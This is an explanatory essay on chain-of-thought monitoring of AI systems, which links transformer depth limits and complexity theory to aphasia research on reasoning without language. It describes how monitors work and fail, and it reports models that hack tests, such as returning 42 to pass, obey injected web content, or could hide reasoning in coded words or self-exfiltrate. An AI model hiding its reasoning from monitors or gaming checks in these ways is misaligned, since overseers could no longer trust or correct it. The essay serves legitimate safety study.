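# Chain-of-thought monitoring and the neuroscience of thought without language

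## What chain-of-thought monitoring is and what it takes for granted

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a way of overseeing artificial intelligence systems by reading the text in which they work through a problem. Given a hard task, a language model usually writes out reasoning before it answers or acts, and developers have a person or a second model read that text for signs of misbehaviour. Humans can reason without language. Some people with severe aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage, can still solve logic problems, and brain imaging places much of human reasoning outside the areas that process language. This evidence would count against monitoring if the method assumed that thinking happens in words, as it may appear to, but it assumes less than that.

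### From tokens to a chain of thought

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and pass the list through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer adjusts the numbers based on the tokens that came before. The numbers for a given token at a given layer are called the hidden state. A forward pass is one run through the stack, from the text so far to a choice of next token. The software then adds the new token to the text and runs the network again.

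A model that must answer "yes" or "no" immediately has very little room to work out the answer. If it first writes three hundred tokens of working, it gets three hundred more forward passes, and each can draw on what the earlier ones wrote. This working is the chain of thought. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) describes it as hidden computation turned into a public record that later passes can reuse or ignore. Some information is lost in the process, because a hidden state can hold several candidate next steps at once, but the model must choose one token to write, which it then rereads as ordinary text. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on chess reasoning, calls this a collapse.

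A chain of thought might reveal misbehaviour because of how developers train the current generation of "reasoning models". They reward the model for a good final answer and mostly leave the chain of thought ungraded. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that the chain of thought can then contain things that training discourages in the answer, including an intention to misbehave. When older models wrote out their steps only because a user asked them to, they were under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless in those steps as in the rest of their output.

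### What a monitor does

Suppose a model is asked to make a failing software test pass. It writes a chain of thought and then proposes an action, such as an edit to a file. Before the edit takes effect, the monitor receives the task, the chain of thought and the proposed edit, along with instructions about what to look for. It returns either a flag or a suspicion score, which the developer compares with a threshold. Korbak and colleagues explain that the developer's system can then block a flagged action, replace it with a safer one, or send the case for closer review. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers now commonly use a language model as the monitor, and that it may see the actions, the chain of thought or both.

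A monitor can find blatant evidence of misbehavior. Korbak and colleagues collect phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" from the chains of thought of misbehaving models. In another of their examples, a model explains that it is transferring money because a website told it to. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants a command in a web page and the model obeys it. The transfer alone could be ordinary work, but the stated reason makes it alarming.

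*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists four sources of evidence for overseers: a model's chain of thought, its internal activations (its hidden states), its actions in the world, and the messages that AI agents send one another. The institute's later primer, *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), defines monitorability broadly, as the degree to which overseers can tell from all such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

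A monitor that raises many false alarms may still be worth running if it is easy to have the model try again. But a monitor can also fail when it has all the information it needs. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three OpenAI models the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and the reference answer for a set of computer-security tasks. Of 34 analyses that human labellers had marked incorrect, the jury marked only 4 incorrect. In one that it missed, the model under review had claimed that null characters inside a string would cause a memory overflow. The jury accepted this claim unanimously, but the human experts rejected it. Judging a technical argument may well be harder than spotting "Let's hack". Still, catching misbehaviour requires the monitor to judge the text correctly,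 which the jury failed to do. It also requires the text to reflect the model's computation, and the relation between language and thought bears on that requirement.

### Necessity and propensity

Korbak and colleagues, some forty researchers from AI companies, government institutes, non-profits and universities, give two reasons to expect the first link to hold.

One is necessity, meaning that a model cannot finish some tasks without reasoning in text. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of dependent steps before it produces the next token. Formal results support this limit. When a task needs more steps, the model has to write intermediate ones into the text, which gives a monitor something to read even if the model would benefit from not revealing its reasoning.

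The monitor may still be unable to understand what it reads, because a model could in principle use tokens as a private code. Korbak and colleagues therefore add a second claim, that humans can "by default" understand the chain of thought, because training on human text leaves models with a strong tendency to use words the way people do. The first claim rests on the model's architecture, but this one rests on a tendency that training can change. Even if both claims hold, they guarantee only that some of the reasoning is readable. A model might write out the harmless part of a plan and work out the rest in its hidden states.

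The argument also depends on the premise that the most harmful things a model could do are hard enough to require written reasoning. The authors think this likely for sabotage, or for a model copying itself out of its developer's control, since both require planning and avoiding detection. They leave the general question open, and they expect more exceptions as people come to hand over high-stakes work routinely, because a model with enough access may need little thought to do damage. The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from an AI industry body, likewise concludes that monitoring works best against harms that are only possible with complex reasoning and will miss harms that need none.

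The other reason is propensity, meaning that models tend to write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. A monitor that relies on this tendency will catch some things it would otherwise miss, but nothing forces the model to keep writing its reasoning out. Training that penalizes long chains of thought might teach it to skip steps, or the model might begin to act on the information that somebody is reading. So when a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, a chain of thought that shows no misbehavior is weak evidence that there was none. The paper acknowledges that it is unclear how much of monitoring's record so far rests on necessity and how much on propensity. This matters because the two could fail at different times and for different reasons.

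Both claims now look weaker. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracks two quantities. No-CoT capability is how hard a problem a model can solve when it must answer at once, without a chain of thought. As it rises, the necessity claim covers fewer tasks. Controllability is how far a model can steer what its chain of thought contains, and there is less reason to expect a model that can do this well to keep thinking aloud out of habit. Better base models and some changes of architecture raise no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on model-written data can raise controllability. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies but still conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent. Taylor and colleagues, who test new models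 before release, also find that many of the properties behind monitorability are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Three things text can do for a thinker

Neither claim is about the nature of thought. A person multiplying 47 by 86 on paper, for example, writes down 282, then 3,760, then adds them to get 4,042. She does the multiplying in her head and uses the paper as a *working memory* to hold the partial results until she needs them. Without the paper, many people would get the answer wrong.

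If somebody asks her afterwards how she did the sum, her answer is a *report*, and whether it is accurate or muddled doesn't affect the result.

Or the thinking itself may consist of words, with one sentence of silent speech leading to the next and no wordless process underneath doing the reasoning. In that case language is the *medium* of her thought.

"Thought is linguistic" is a claim about the medium of thought. Someone who rejects it can still believe that language plays the other two roles, because a person who does arithmetic without any words may still need the paper and may still describe correctly what she did. When people with aphasia solve logic problems, that is evidence against language as the medium of their logic, but it doesn't settle whether a transformer needs scratch paper. Evidence that thought is linguistic wouldn't help a monitor much either, since a thinker could think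 in words without writing any of them down.

The necessity claim requires text to serve as a legible working memory, while the propensity claim requires it to be an accurate report. A model may also use text that it could have done without, so that the text serves as working memory too, but even then monitoring requires only that the text match what happened in the model. Neither claim requires text to be the medium of thought.

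Li and colleagues credit earlier work with a similar distinction between chain of thought as rationalisation and chain of thought as computation, which roughly correspond to report and working memory. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) ties the difference to task difficulty, so a model may write out its reasoning for both easy and hard problems but rely on it only for the hard ones. The paper tests for this reliance by inserting errors into the chain of thought and checking whether the rest of the output follows them.

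*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) makes the sharpest attack on the whole vocabulary, arguing that treating these tokens as thoughts is wishful and creates false confidence. This is a strong argument against treating the chain of thought as the medium of thought, or trusting it as a report. It is a weaker argument against treating it as working memory, because figures on scrap paper are not thoughts either, and a teacher can still see from them where a pupil went wrong. The argument could be more serious for legibility, because a reader would learn nothing from the tokens if they helped the model for reasons unconnected with their meaning.

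The case for monitoring is weaker without the claim that language is the medium of thought. If all serious thinking had to be in words, every capable reasoner would have to produce them, whatever its design. Without that claim, the need for models to write out their reasoning depends on a particular fact about transformers, and engineers can build other kinds of models.

### Coverage and faithfulness

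How well a chain of thought matches the computation behind it has two parts. *Coverage* is how much of the reasoning that shaped an output appears in the text. *Faithfulness* is how much of the reasoning in the text produced the output. We can return to the model with the failing test and pretend that its reasoning comes in neat steps.

| Step | Used | Written |
|---|---|---|
| The test tries the function on one input only | yes | yes |
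| The expected output for that input is 42 | yes | yes |
| Returning 42 every time will pass the test | yes | yes |
| A real repair would take a long rewrite | yes | no |
| Nobody will read the code once the test passes | yes | no |
| The old code was needlessly complicated | no | yes |

The model used five steps and wrote four, three of which it had used. Coverage is the share of used steps that it wrote, 3/5. Faithfulness is the share of written steps that it used, 3/4. A model can score high on one measure and much lower on the other. If it uses five steps but writes only one of them, its faithfulness is 1 and its coverage is 1/5. A model that writes all five and invents five more has a coverage of 1 and a faithfulness of 1/2. The second model would usually be more useful to a monitor.

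Neither fraction determines whether the monitor succeeds. Here the text includes the plan to return 42 every time, which should be enough for the monitor to flag it. If the model had written the step about the long rewrite instead, both fractions would be the same, but the text would no longer contain the clearest evidence.

The literature often uses "faithfulness" for both ideas. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) divides it into causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Completeness, which requires the text to disclose every critical cause, is the same as coverage. A written step is causally relevant if it made any difference. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) instead lists sufficiency, completeness and necessity, and stresses that these are logically independent. For example, an answer can depend on the text even though the text omits part of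 the prompt that mattered.

The ambiguity affects how people read a common experiment. Researchers put a misleading hint in a prompt, the model changes its answer to match, and the chain of thought never mentions the hint. People usually call such a chain of thought unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that the text may only be incomplete, since no summary names every influence. Omitting the hint by itself lowers coverage, while faithfulness falls if the reasons the text does give played no part in the answer. When the answer changes and the text barely does, there is reason to suspect that both coverage and faithfulness are low.

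"Coverage" can also mean that a chain of thought contains all the reasoning a human reader would need to reach the same answer. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) test for this in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They had a language model grade chains of thought from 0 to 4 on hard problems that the tested models had solved, and five models averaged between 95 and 99 percent of full marks. But a text can lead a reader to the answer through reasoning the model never used, and the researchers state explicitly that their scores do not measure faithfulness.

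Nobody can fill in the "used" column for a real model. Emmons and colleagues say researchers cannot yet fully interpret a network's internal computation as a process of reasoning. Hidden states do not come divided into steps, and any division is partly arbitrary. If we split "a real repair would take a long rewrite" into two steps, coverage drops from 3/5 to 3/6 with no change in the model. Use is also a matter of degree. Li and colleagues found a pattern in one model's hidden states that correlated with identifying a security flaw, and suppressed it. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. The model seems to have used that step somewhat, in some of the cases. Researchers therefore test for narrower things. They alter a written step to see whether the answer changes, plant a hint and look for it in the text, or withhold the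 chain of thought to see what the model can still solve.

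## Why long reasoning in a language model passes through text

The claim that a transformer has to write out long reasoning depends on how information can move through the network. Each layer draws only on what the layer below produced for the current token and earlier ones, so information can move up through the layers and forward through the text, but not down. For example, layer 41 can use a result computed at layer 40, for the current token and every later one, but layer 10 can't use that result for any token.

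Writing text lets a model overcome this limit, because each token it writes enters the first layer on the next forward pass. Korbak and colleagues point out that information has no other way to get from later layers back to earlier ones.

Suppose each layer can do one step that depends on the step before. A model with 60 layers can then do at most 60 dependent steps before it must write a token. If it writes 300 tokens of working and then a one-token answer, it runs 301 forward passes and can do up to 301 × 60, or 18,060, dependent steps. Any sequence of more than 60 dependent steps has to pass through at least one written token.

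The tokens help in this way only if their content depends on the work so far. A model that writes 300 dots gets 300 extra columns of hidden states, which let it work on many things in parallel, but its longest sequence of dependent steps is still 60.

A real layer does more than one step. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) defines opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. For a standard transformer, this is proportional to the number of layers, according to *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), if the chain of thought counts as readable and the hidden states count as unreadable. The absolute numbers are large because they count elementary operations. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper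 bound of 21,235 for one of Google's Gemma 4 models on a text of 256,000 tokens. Nobody knows how many of these operations a step of a plan takes, so the measure is more useful for comparing designs than for estimating how much a given model could plan without readable intermediate steps.

### What one forward pass can compute

Complexity theorists study the same limit using circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates without loops. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from its input to its output. The class TC0 contains the problems that circuits can solve under these conditions:

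- The depth stays constant as the input length n grows.
- The number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.
- The gates are AND, OR, NOT and majority (which outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1), and each can take any number of inputs.

Majority gates let a circuit count, so TC0 circuits can multiply two long numbers and sort a list.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that one forward pass of a transformer stays within TC0. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) states the assumptions: the number of layers is fixed, the text is at most polynomially long in n, and the network stores its numbers with O(log n) bits of precision. For a text of a million tokens, log n is about 20 bits, enough to give every position its own label. Precision must be limited because a number with unlimited digits could hold an unlimited record of the computation. The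 proof does not depend on how the model was trained, so it covers every setting of the weights.

Other assumptions give similar results. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) reports that a model with a constant number of bits and rounding after every operation falls within the smaller class AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates. *Let Me Think!* (2025) uses a version in which a TC0 circuit only has to approximate the transformer's output, with an error that shrinks exponentially. An overview, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), finds that essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought put them inside TC0. They may well be weaker, since researchers conjecture that they can't solve some TC0 problems either.

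### What written steps add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the limit changes when the model can write before it answers. In the table, CoT(t) is the set of problems that a fixed-depth transformer with O(log n) bits of precision can solve by writing about t tokens.

| Tokens written | What the model can solve | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
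| None | At most what constant-depth circuits with counting can solve | CoT(0) ⊆ TC0 |
| About log n | At most what a computer can solve with memory of about log n bits | CoT(log n) ⊆ L |
| About n | Everything a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise, and at most what a machine with memory proportional to n can | Regular ⊆ CoT(n) ⊆ Context-sensitive |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly what a computer can solve in polynomial time | CoT(poly n) = P |

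A few written steps add little computational power, since L is fairly close to TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that many sequential problems may need a number of steps proportional to the input's length. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) also attributes the last row to them.

In the proofs, the transformer typically imitates a simpler machine. It writes the machine's current state and memory contents as tokens, reads them back, and carries out one step of the machine's program. The transformer needs only enough layers for a single step.

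Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) show in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that without a chain of thought, a transformer's depth limits the number of serial computations it can perform. With T written steps, that number can rise to T. With polynomially many steps, transformers can solve the problems in P/poly, a class larger than P because it allows a different circuit for each input length. According to *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (2024), Feng and colleagues (2023) constructed fixed-depth transformers that evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations by writing out the steps.

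If no setting of a model's weights can solve a problem without writing, no training method can produce a model that does so. But even when a suitable setting exists, training may fail to find it, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge. The case for monitoring relies mainly on results showing that no suitable setting exists.

### Five cups and n swaps

Five cups labelled A to E stand in a row. Someone calls out a series of swaps, and the task is to say where each cup ends up.

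| Swap | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Positions 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Positions 1 and 3 | C E B D A |

The order of the swaps matters, because doing the second swap before the first produces E A C D B instead of B E C D A.

If a model writes the arrangement after every swap, each step only requires it to find the last arrangement and the next swap, exchange two letters, and write the result. Each step takes the same few layers whether the list has ten swaps or ten thousand, and the chain of thought grows in proportion to the number of swaps.

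A model that must answer at once has to combine all n swaps in one forward pass. If it applies one swap per layer, it can handle only as many swaps as it has layers. It can handle more by working out the combined effect of each pair of neighbouring swaps, then combining those results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take ten rounds, and a million take twenty. Because the number of rounds still grows with n, a model with a fixed number of layers can handle only a limited number of swaps, unless some other method needs only a constant number of rounds.

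With two cups there is a shortcut. The final arrangement depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, so the circuit can just count them. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) notes that constant-depth shortcuts exist whenever the possible rearrangements form a solvable group. This condition holds for up to four cups and first fails at five.

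This matters because of a theorem David Barrington published in 1989. Let P and Q be two ways of rearranging the cups. We do P only if one fact is true and Q only if a second fact is true, then undo whichever of them we did, P first and then Q. If either fact is false, the moves cancel and the cups return to where they started, but if both are true, a suitable choice of P and Q leaves the cups rearranged, so the result gives the logical "and" of the two facts. With five cups this trick can be nested to any depth, whereas with four or fewer it stops working after a few levels. Five cups are therefore enough to evaluate any logical formula, given enough moves. The moves can all be swaps, because four swaps are enough to produce any arrangement of five cups.

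Tracking five cups is complete for NC1, the class of problems that circuits can solve with polynomially many two-input gates and a depth of about log n. If TC0's constant-depth circuits could track the cups for every n, they could solve everything in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1. Most complexity theorists believe the two classes differ. If they are right, no fixed-depth transformer within the TC0 limit can track five cups through arbitrarily many swaps without writing anything down.

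He and colleagues tested this on small transformers, most of them with four layers, trained from scratch. One of their tasks uses the 60 rearrangements of five items that an even number of swaps can produce. Each input token is one rearrangement, and the model must give the combined effect of 8 to 128 of them. Models that wrote the running result after every rearrangement solved the task at every length. When the researchers erased that text, accuracy fell to 1 in 60, the level of guessing. Models trained without a chain of thought did well on short lists but failed on longer ones, though deeper models could handle longer lists. Models that wrote fewer steps than there were rearrangements did not solve the task either.

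The paper also proves a general lower bound on the accuracy a model loses when its chain of thought is removed. It defines a task's ceiling, c, as the best accuracy that any constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit can reach. If the model's accuracy with its chain of thought is a, then replacing the chain with filler or a copy of the question lowers accuracy by at least a − c. For the 60 arrangements, c is close to 1/60 on long lists if an unproved assumption about circuits holds.

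Trained models often fail well before they reach their formal limits. In *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026), transformers with two and six layers got at most 14.4 percent of five-item sequences of length 40 exactly right, even though they had trained on sequences that long. Combining the elements of such a sequence in pairs would take only six rounds. The formal limit is therefore a poor guide to where a particular model fails, which has to be measured.

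### Whether the proofs of autumn 2026 settled the conjecture

TC0 ≠ NC1 still appears to be a conjecture, even though AI systems proved many results in complexity theory in autumn 2026. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, from November 2026, calls it a standard conjecture, and *The Lagrangian Brain*, from the same month, includes the qualification "unless" the two classes are equal.

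The best-known results of the season concern other questions. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) highlights L = BPL among the proofs that OpenAI released in October. This result means that random choices add no power to computers with very little memory. It equates two classes, neither of which is TC0 or NC1. In November Anthropic proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. This proof does separate two classes, but it applies to circuits that add and multiply, which could be much weaker than circuits of logic gates. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in the blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the proof does not supply a technique for separating the traditional classes.

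The missing proof may be closer than it looks. When Chen and Tell wrote *Bootstrapping Results for Threshold Circuits "Just Beyond" Known Lower Bounds* (2018), the best bounds showed only that some problems need slightly more than n wires in a TC0 circuit. They proved that a very mild improvement would be enough, namely showing that certain NC1-complete problems need n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires in circuits of depth d, for every c > 1 and all sufficiently large d.

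The case for monitoring would probably hold even if TC0 turned out to equal NC1. Constant-depth circuits could then track the cups, but a transformer might still be unable to, since it may be weaker than TC0. Written steps would also still add power as long as TC0 differs from P, which is a safer assumption.

Under the stricter assumption of constant precision, the cups result doesn't depend on a conjecture, because tracking five items lies outside AC0, as Li, Liu and colleagues note. Deployed models do use numbers with a fixed number of bits, which may make this assumption seem more realistic. But it also rules out tracking just two cups through a long list of swaps, because AC0 circuits can't tell whether the number of swaps is odd or even.

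### What the argument leaves open

The argument applies only to long sequences of dependent steps, and a task can take a lot of work without involving such a sequence. Searching ten thousand emails for a password is tedious for a person, but each email can be checked separately, so a network can in principle check them in parallel in a few layers. Many tasks that people find hard could be like this. A short plan may also fit within the available layers, even if every step depends on the last. For tasks of either kind, the argument does not imply that a model must write anything, and experiments are needed to measure how much current models can do without writing.

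Even for a serial task, He and colleagues point out, a proof that no shallow circuit solves every case leaves open the possibility that one could solve all but a vanishing fraction of them. A model might then need its chain of thought only for rare, awkward cases, and a monitor would see nothing useful in the ordinary ones. Their ceiling is meant to address this by measuring average accuracy, but researchers know its value for only a few artificial tasks, and nobody has calculated it for sabotaging a codebase.

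The mathematics also doesn't require the written tokens to be readable. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements, so a model could assign an ordinary word to each and write "lemon, river, Tuesday" in place of the letters. A later forward pass could decode these words just as well, and every theorem above would still hold. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry about 16.6 bits, but an arrangement of the cups needs only 6.9, so a model could use the rest to pass along information unrelated to the cups.

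Finally, the argument assumes that information can return to the bottom of the network only as text. If engineers let the network feed its hidden states back into earlier layers, it can take as many steps as it has loops without producing text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that looped transformers can do any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations.

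## Reasoning in people who have lost language

A transformer's unwritten reasoning is limited because information flows through it in only one direction. Areas of the human brain send signals back as well as forward, so a person could in principle reason at length without producing a word, even silently. The most direct evidence that people can do this comes from patients who had language for most of their lives and then lost much of it.

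### Testing what a patient has lost

Aphasia usually follows a stroke on the left side of the brain, and it takes several forms. People with *global aphasia* have severe trouble both producing and understanding language. People with *agrammatic aphasia* mainly lose grammar. They may know what "diver" and "dolphin" mean, yet be unable to tell from a sentence which one splashed the other. In *Wernicke's aphasia*, speech flows easily but makes little sense, and comprehension is poor.

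Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, give "The diver splashed the dolphin" as an example of a reversible sentence. Either could splash the other, so a patient needs the grammar to work out who did what. With "The diver ate the sandwich", a patient could guess the meaning from the nouns.

In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) gave several tests to three men with severe aphasia. In one, the patient heard or read a sentence and chose between two pictures, which showed the same characters with their roles swapped. Half the sentences were passive ("The lion was killed by the man"), so a patient who always took the first noun as the doer would get only half the sentences right.

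| Test | Guessing | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a spoken word to a picture (of 66) | 16.5 | 60 | 61 | 60 |
| Judge whether two spoken words mean the same (of 160) | 80 | 123 | 145 | 121 |
| Understand spoken reversible sentences (of 100) | 50 | 49 | 32 | 38 |
| Understand written reversible sentences (of 100) | 50 | 42 | 43 | 49 |
| Judge whether a written sentence is grammatical (of 40) | 20 | 26 | 35 | 21 |
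| Name pictures aloud (of 60) | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Name pictures in writing (of 60) | – | 24 | 0 | 2 |

The men understood most single words but did no better than guessing on reversible sentences. Poor memory probably doesn't explain this, because each man could compare strings of three to five digits, which Varley and colleagues consider enough to remember the test sentences. S.O. could spot most ungrammatical sentences, though he couldn't use grammar to work out what a sentence meant.

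The labels used for the men's aphasia are less precise than their test scores. Varley and colleagues emphasise the men's loss of grammar, while a later paper, *The Language Network Is Recruited but Not Required for Nonverbal Event Semantics*, describes S.A. and P.R. as having global aphasia. Both descriptions are fair, but "global" could suggest that the men had no language left, when they clearly still had many words.

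### What a single patient can show

Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) argue in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* that if a kind of reasoning requires language, nobody without language should be able to do it. One well-documented patient who has lost language but can still reason in that way is therefore enough to refute the claim that such reasoning requires language. Even many patients who have lost both abilities are much weaker evidence for the claim, because their losses could mean that the reasoning depends on language or only that a stroke damaged both.

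A patient can refute the claim that reasoning needs some part of language only if the patient has lost that part. Someone who has lost grammar but kept words can refute the view that reasoning needs grammar, but not the view that it needs words. The task also has to be hard, because a patient with a little language left might use it to solve an easy problem. No patient can refute the weaker claim that language *helps* with reasoning, because a patient who reasons well without language might have reasoned better with it.

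### Causes, beliefs and sums

In 2000 Rosemary Varley and Michael Siegal reported that a patient with agrammatic aphasia could still reason about causes and about other people's beliefs. Later evidence on causal reasoning is mixed. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) mentions a study in which two people with aphasia had to arrange pictures into a story. One did badly, possibly because of poor vision.

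Psychologists usually test reasoning about beliefs with a false-belief task. In a typical version, Ann puts her keys in a drawer and leaves, and Ben moves them to a shelf. To predict that Ann will look in the drawer, a person has to distinguish what Ann believes from what is true. A second-order task tests reasoning about beliefs about beliefs, such as what Ben thinks Ann believes. Some researchers suspected that this requires grammar, because "Ben thinks that Ann believes that the keys are in the drawer" puts one sentence inside another.

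Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2006), in *Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient*, tested a patient, PH, who had lost the grammar for this kind of embedded sentence. PH was nearly perfect on first-order tasks and on a new second-order task that used no words. The researchers conclude that adults don't need grammar to reason about beliefs. Because PH also did well on a test of how much certainty different mental-state words imply, they leave open whether the meanings of such words are essential.

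Baldo and colleagues point out, though, that PH did very badly on a card-sorting test of problem solving. People whose language declines gradually may also have trouble understanding other people's false beliefs. *Theory of mind deficits in non-fluent primary progressive aphasia* (2025) reports that 14 people with a degenerative disease that erodes grammar were less accurate than healthy controls on wordless false-belief videos, and that their ability to produce complex sentences best predicted their scores. However, their performance on tests of attention and memory also predicted their scores, and a spreading disease is even less likely than a stroke to damage only the language areas.

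Varley and colleagues designed arithmetic problems that resemble reversible sentences. Swapping the numbers in 59 − 13 changes the answer, just as swapping the nouns changes who splashed whom, so the men had to notice which number came first. S.A. got all 40 of these subtractions right, P.R. 37 and S.O. 35. The researchers also used brackets as a counterpart to a clause inside a sentence. The answer to 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24. The men got 45, 52 and 43 of 64 such problems right. Only 7 of their 52 errors came from working left to right, so they understood the structure even when they got the answer wrong.

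The men don't seem to have calculated in number words. S.A. counted out the correct quantity for 76 percent of spoken number words and 100 percent of digits. He matched only 46 percent of larger spoken numbers to the same numbers in digits. If he had been translating each problem into number words, his errors with them should have hurt his arithmetic, yet he scored 19 out of 20 on each of the four basic operations.

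Varley and colleagues had no control group, so the scores show that the men could do arithmetic but not how much ability they had lost. S.O., a former university professor with advanced mathematical skills, got 13 out of 20 multiplications and 11 out of 20 divisions right, which may well be a decline. The men could also write down intermediate results. This doesn't weaken the case that arithmetic doesn't require grammar, but the men may have used their notes as external working memory.

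### Finding hidden rules

Kean and colleagues extended this work to formal logic with two severely agrammatic men, who both scored at or near chance on several tests of grammar. One was S.A. again, now 78, who had lived with aphasia since an infection damaged his brain at 45. The other was G.S., 50, who had a stroke at 48.

The main task was to discover a rule that turns one list of numbers into another. In one example, the list 5 7 becomes 7 5 7. The rule could be "copy the last number to the front" or "write the list backwards, then forwards again without repeating the number in the middle". The next list, 8 6 3, shows which is right, because the first rule gives 3 8 6 3 and the second gives 3 6 8 6 3. Participants wrote an answer, learned whether it was right, and revised their guess about the rule.

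There were 40 such rules, with up to 14 lists for each, and the whole test was done on paper. The researchers moved on once a participant had four right in a row. S.A. solved 19 of the 25 rules he attempted (76 percent), and G.S. solved 39 of 40. Neither differed significantly from the controls, 40 people of similar age with no brain damage. However, each control did ten rules in a single sitting, while the patients did about four to six at a time over several sessions, which may have given the patients more practice and less fatigue.

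When there was time, the researchers sometimes asked the patients to show the rule. G.S. drew diagrams of "reverse the numbers" and of a rule that inserts each number's position after it, so that 7 4 would become 7 1 4 2. According to an MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences news article on the study, the patients could also convey rules by gesture. The drawings suggest that G.S. had grasped a general rule rather than relying on a sense of which answers looked right. They also show that a person can report their reasoning without words.

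The second task was a standard test of matrix reasoning, in which a person chooses one of five images to complete a pattern of shapes. S.A. scored 25 out of 30 and G.S. scored 26. The test's publishers convert these to T-scores, which have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10 among people of the same age. S.A.'s T-score was 73 and G.S.'s was 68. S.A.'s was higher despite his lower raw score because people of 78 usually solve fewer of these puzzles than people of 50. If the scores follow a bell curve, only about 1 person in 90 of S.A.'s age would do better, and about 1 in 28 of G.S.'s. Either man may have scored higher before his illness, but it is hard to see how they could have done this well if the task required the grammar that both had lost.

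In *Global aphasia and the language of thought*, the philosopher Fred Adams (2020) takes earlier patients as evidence for Jerry Fodor's theory that people think in an inner code with its own structure, distinct from English or any other spoken language. These cases are consistent with the theory but don't establish it. They show that some reasoning survives without grammar, and that reasoning could use a sentence-like code, mental images, or something else.

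### Comparing one patient with a group

To say that a patient "does not differ" from controls, researchers need a test for a group of one. The obvious approach is to see how many standard deviations the patient falls from the control average. But that treats the average and the standard deviation as exact, when both are only estimates from a limited number of people, so it finds too many deficits. Kean and colleagues used a correction by Crawford and Howell:

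t = (x − M) / (s × √((n + 1)/n)), with n − 1 degrees of freedom

Here x is the patient's score, M is the controls' average, s is their standard deviation and n is the number of controls. The square root allows for the error in the estimated average. Comparing t with the t-distribution, which has thicker tails than the bell curve, allows for the error in the estimated standard deviation.

Suppose the 40 controls solved 87 percent of the rules on average, with a standard deviation of 17 points. These two figures are invented, but the patients' scores are real. The denominator of t is 17 × √(41/40), or about 17.2. For S.A., t = (76 − 87)/17.2 = −0.64, and for G.S., t = (97.5 − 87)/17.2 = 0.61. With 39 degrees of freedom, a difference at least as large as S.A.'s would occur by chance about 53 percent of the time, so it would not be evidence of a deficit. For the real comparison, Kean and colleagues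 report p-values that are all above 0.499.

However, the test is not very sensitive. With the invented figures, a patient would have to score below about 52 percent for the difference to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. Somebody who solved 55 percent of the rules would count as "not significantly different" from people who solved 87 percent. With only five controls, the threshold would fall to about 35 percent. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that reasoning is intact. The scores themselves are better evidence, especially the 39 out of 40.

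### Larger groups point the other way

Baldo and colleagues have tested far more patients and reached a different view. In their first study, in 2005, they gave a card-sorting test to 41 people who had had strokes. The patient has to work out whether to sort the cards by the number, shape or colour of the figures on them, and is told only "correct" or "incorrect" after each attempt. The rule later changes without warning. Patients with worse language did worse on this test, but their language scores were unrelated to how well they copied patterns with blocks.

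In 2010 the same group tested people with aphasia on coloured matrix puzzles. The participants had more trouble with items that required relating several features than with items that only required continuing a visual pattern. S.A. and G.S., by contrast, excelled at much the same kind of puzzle.

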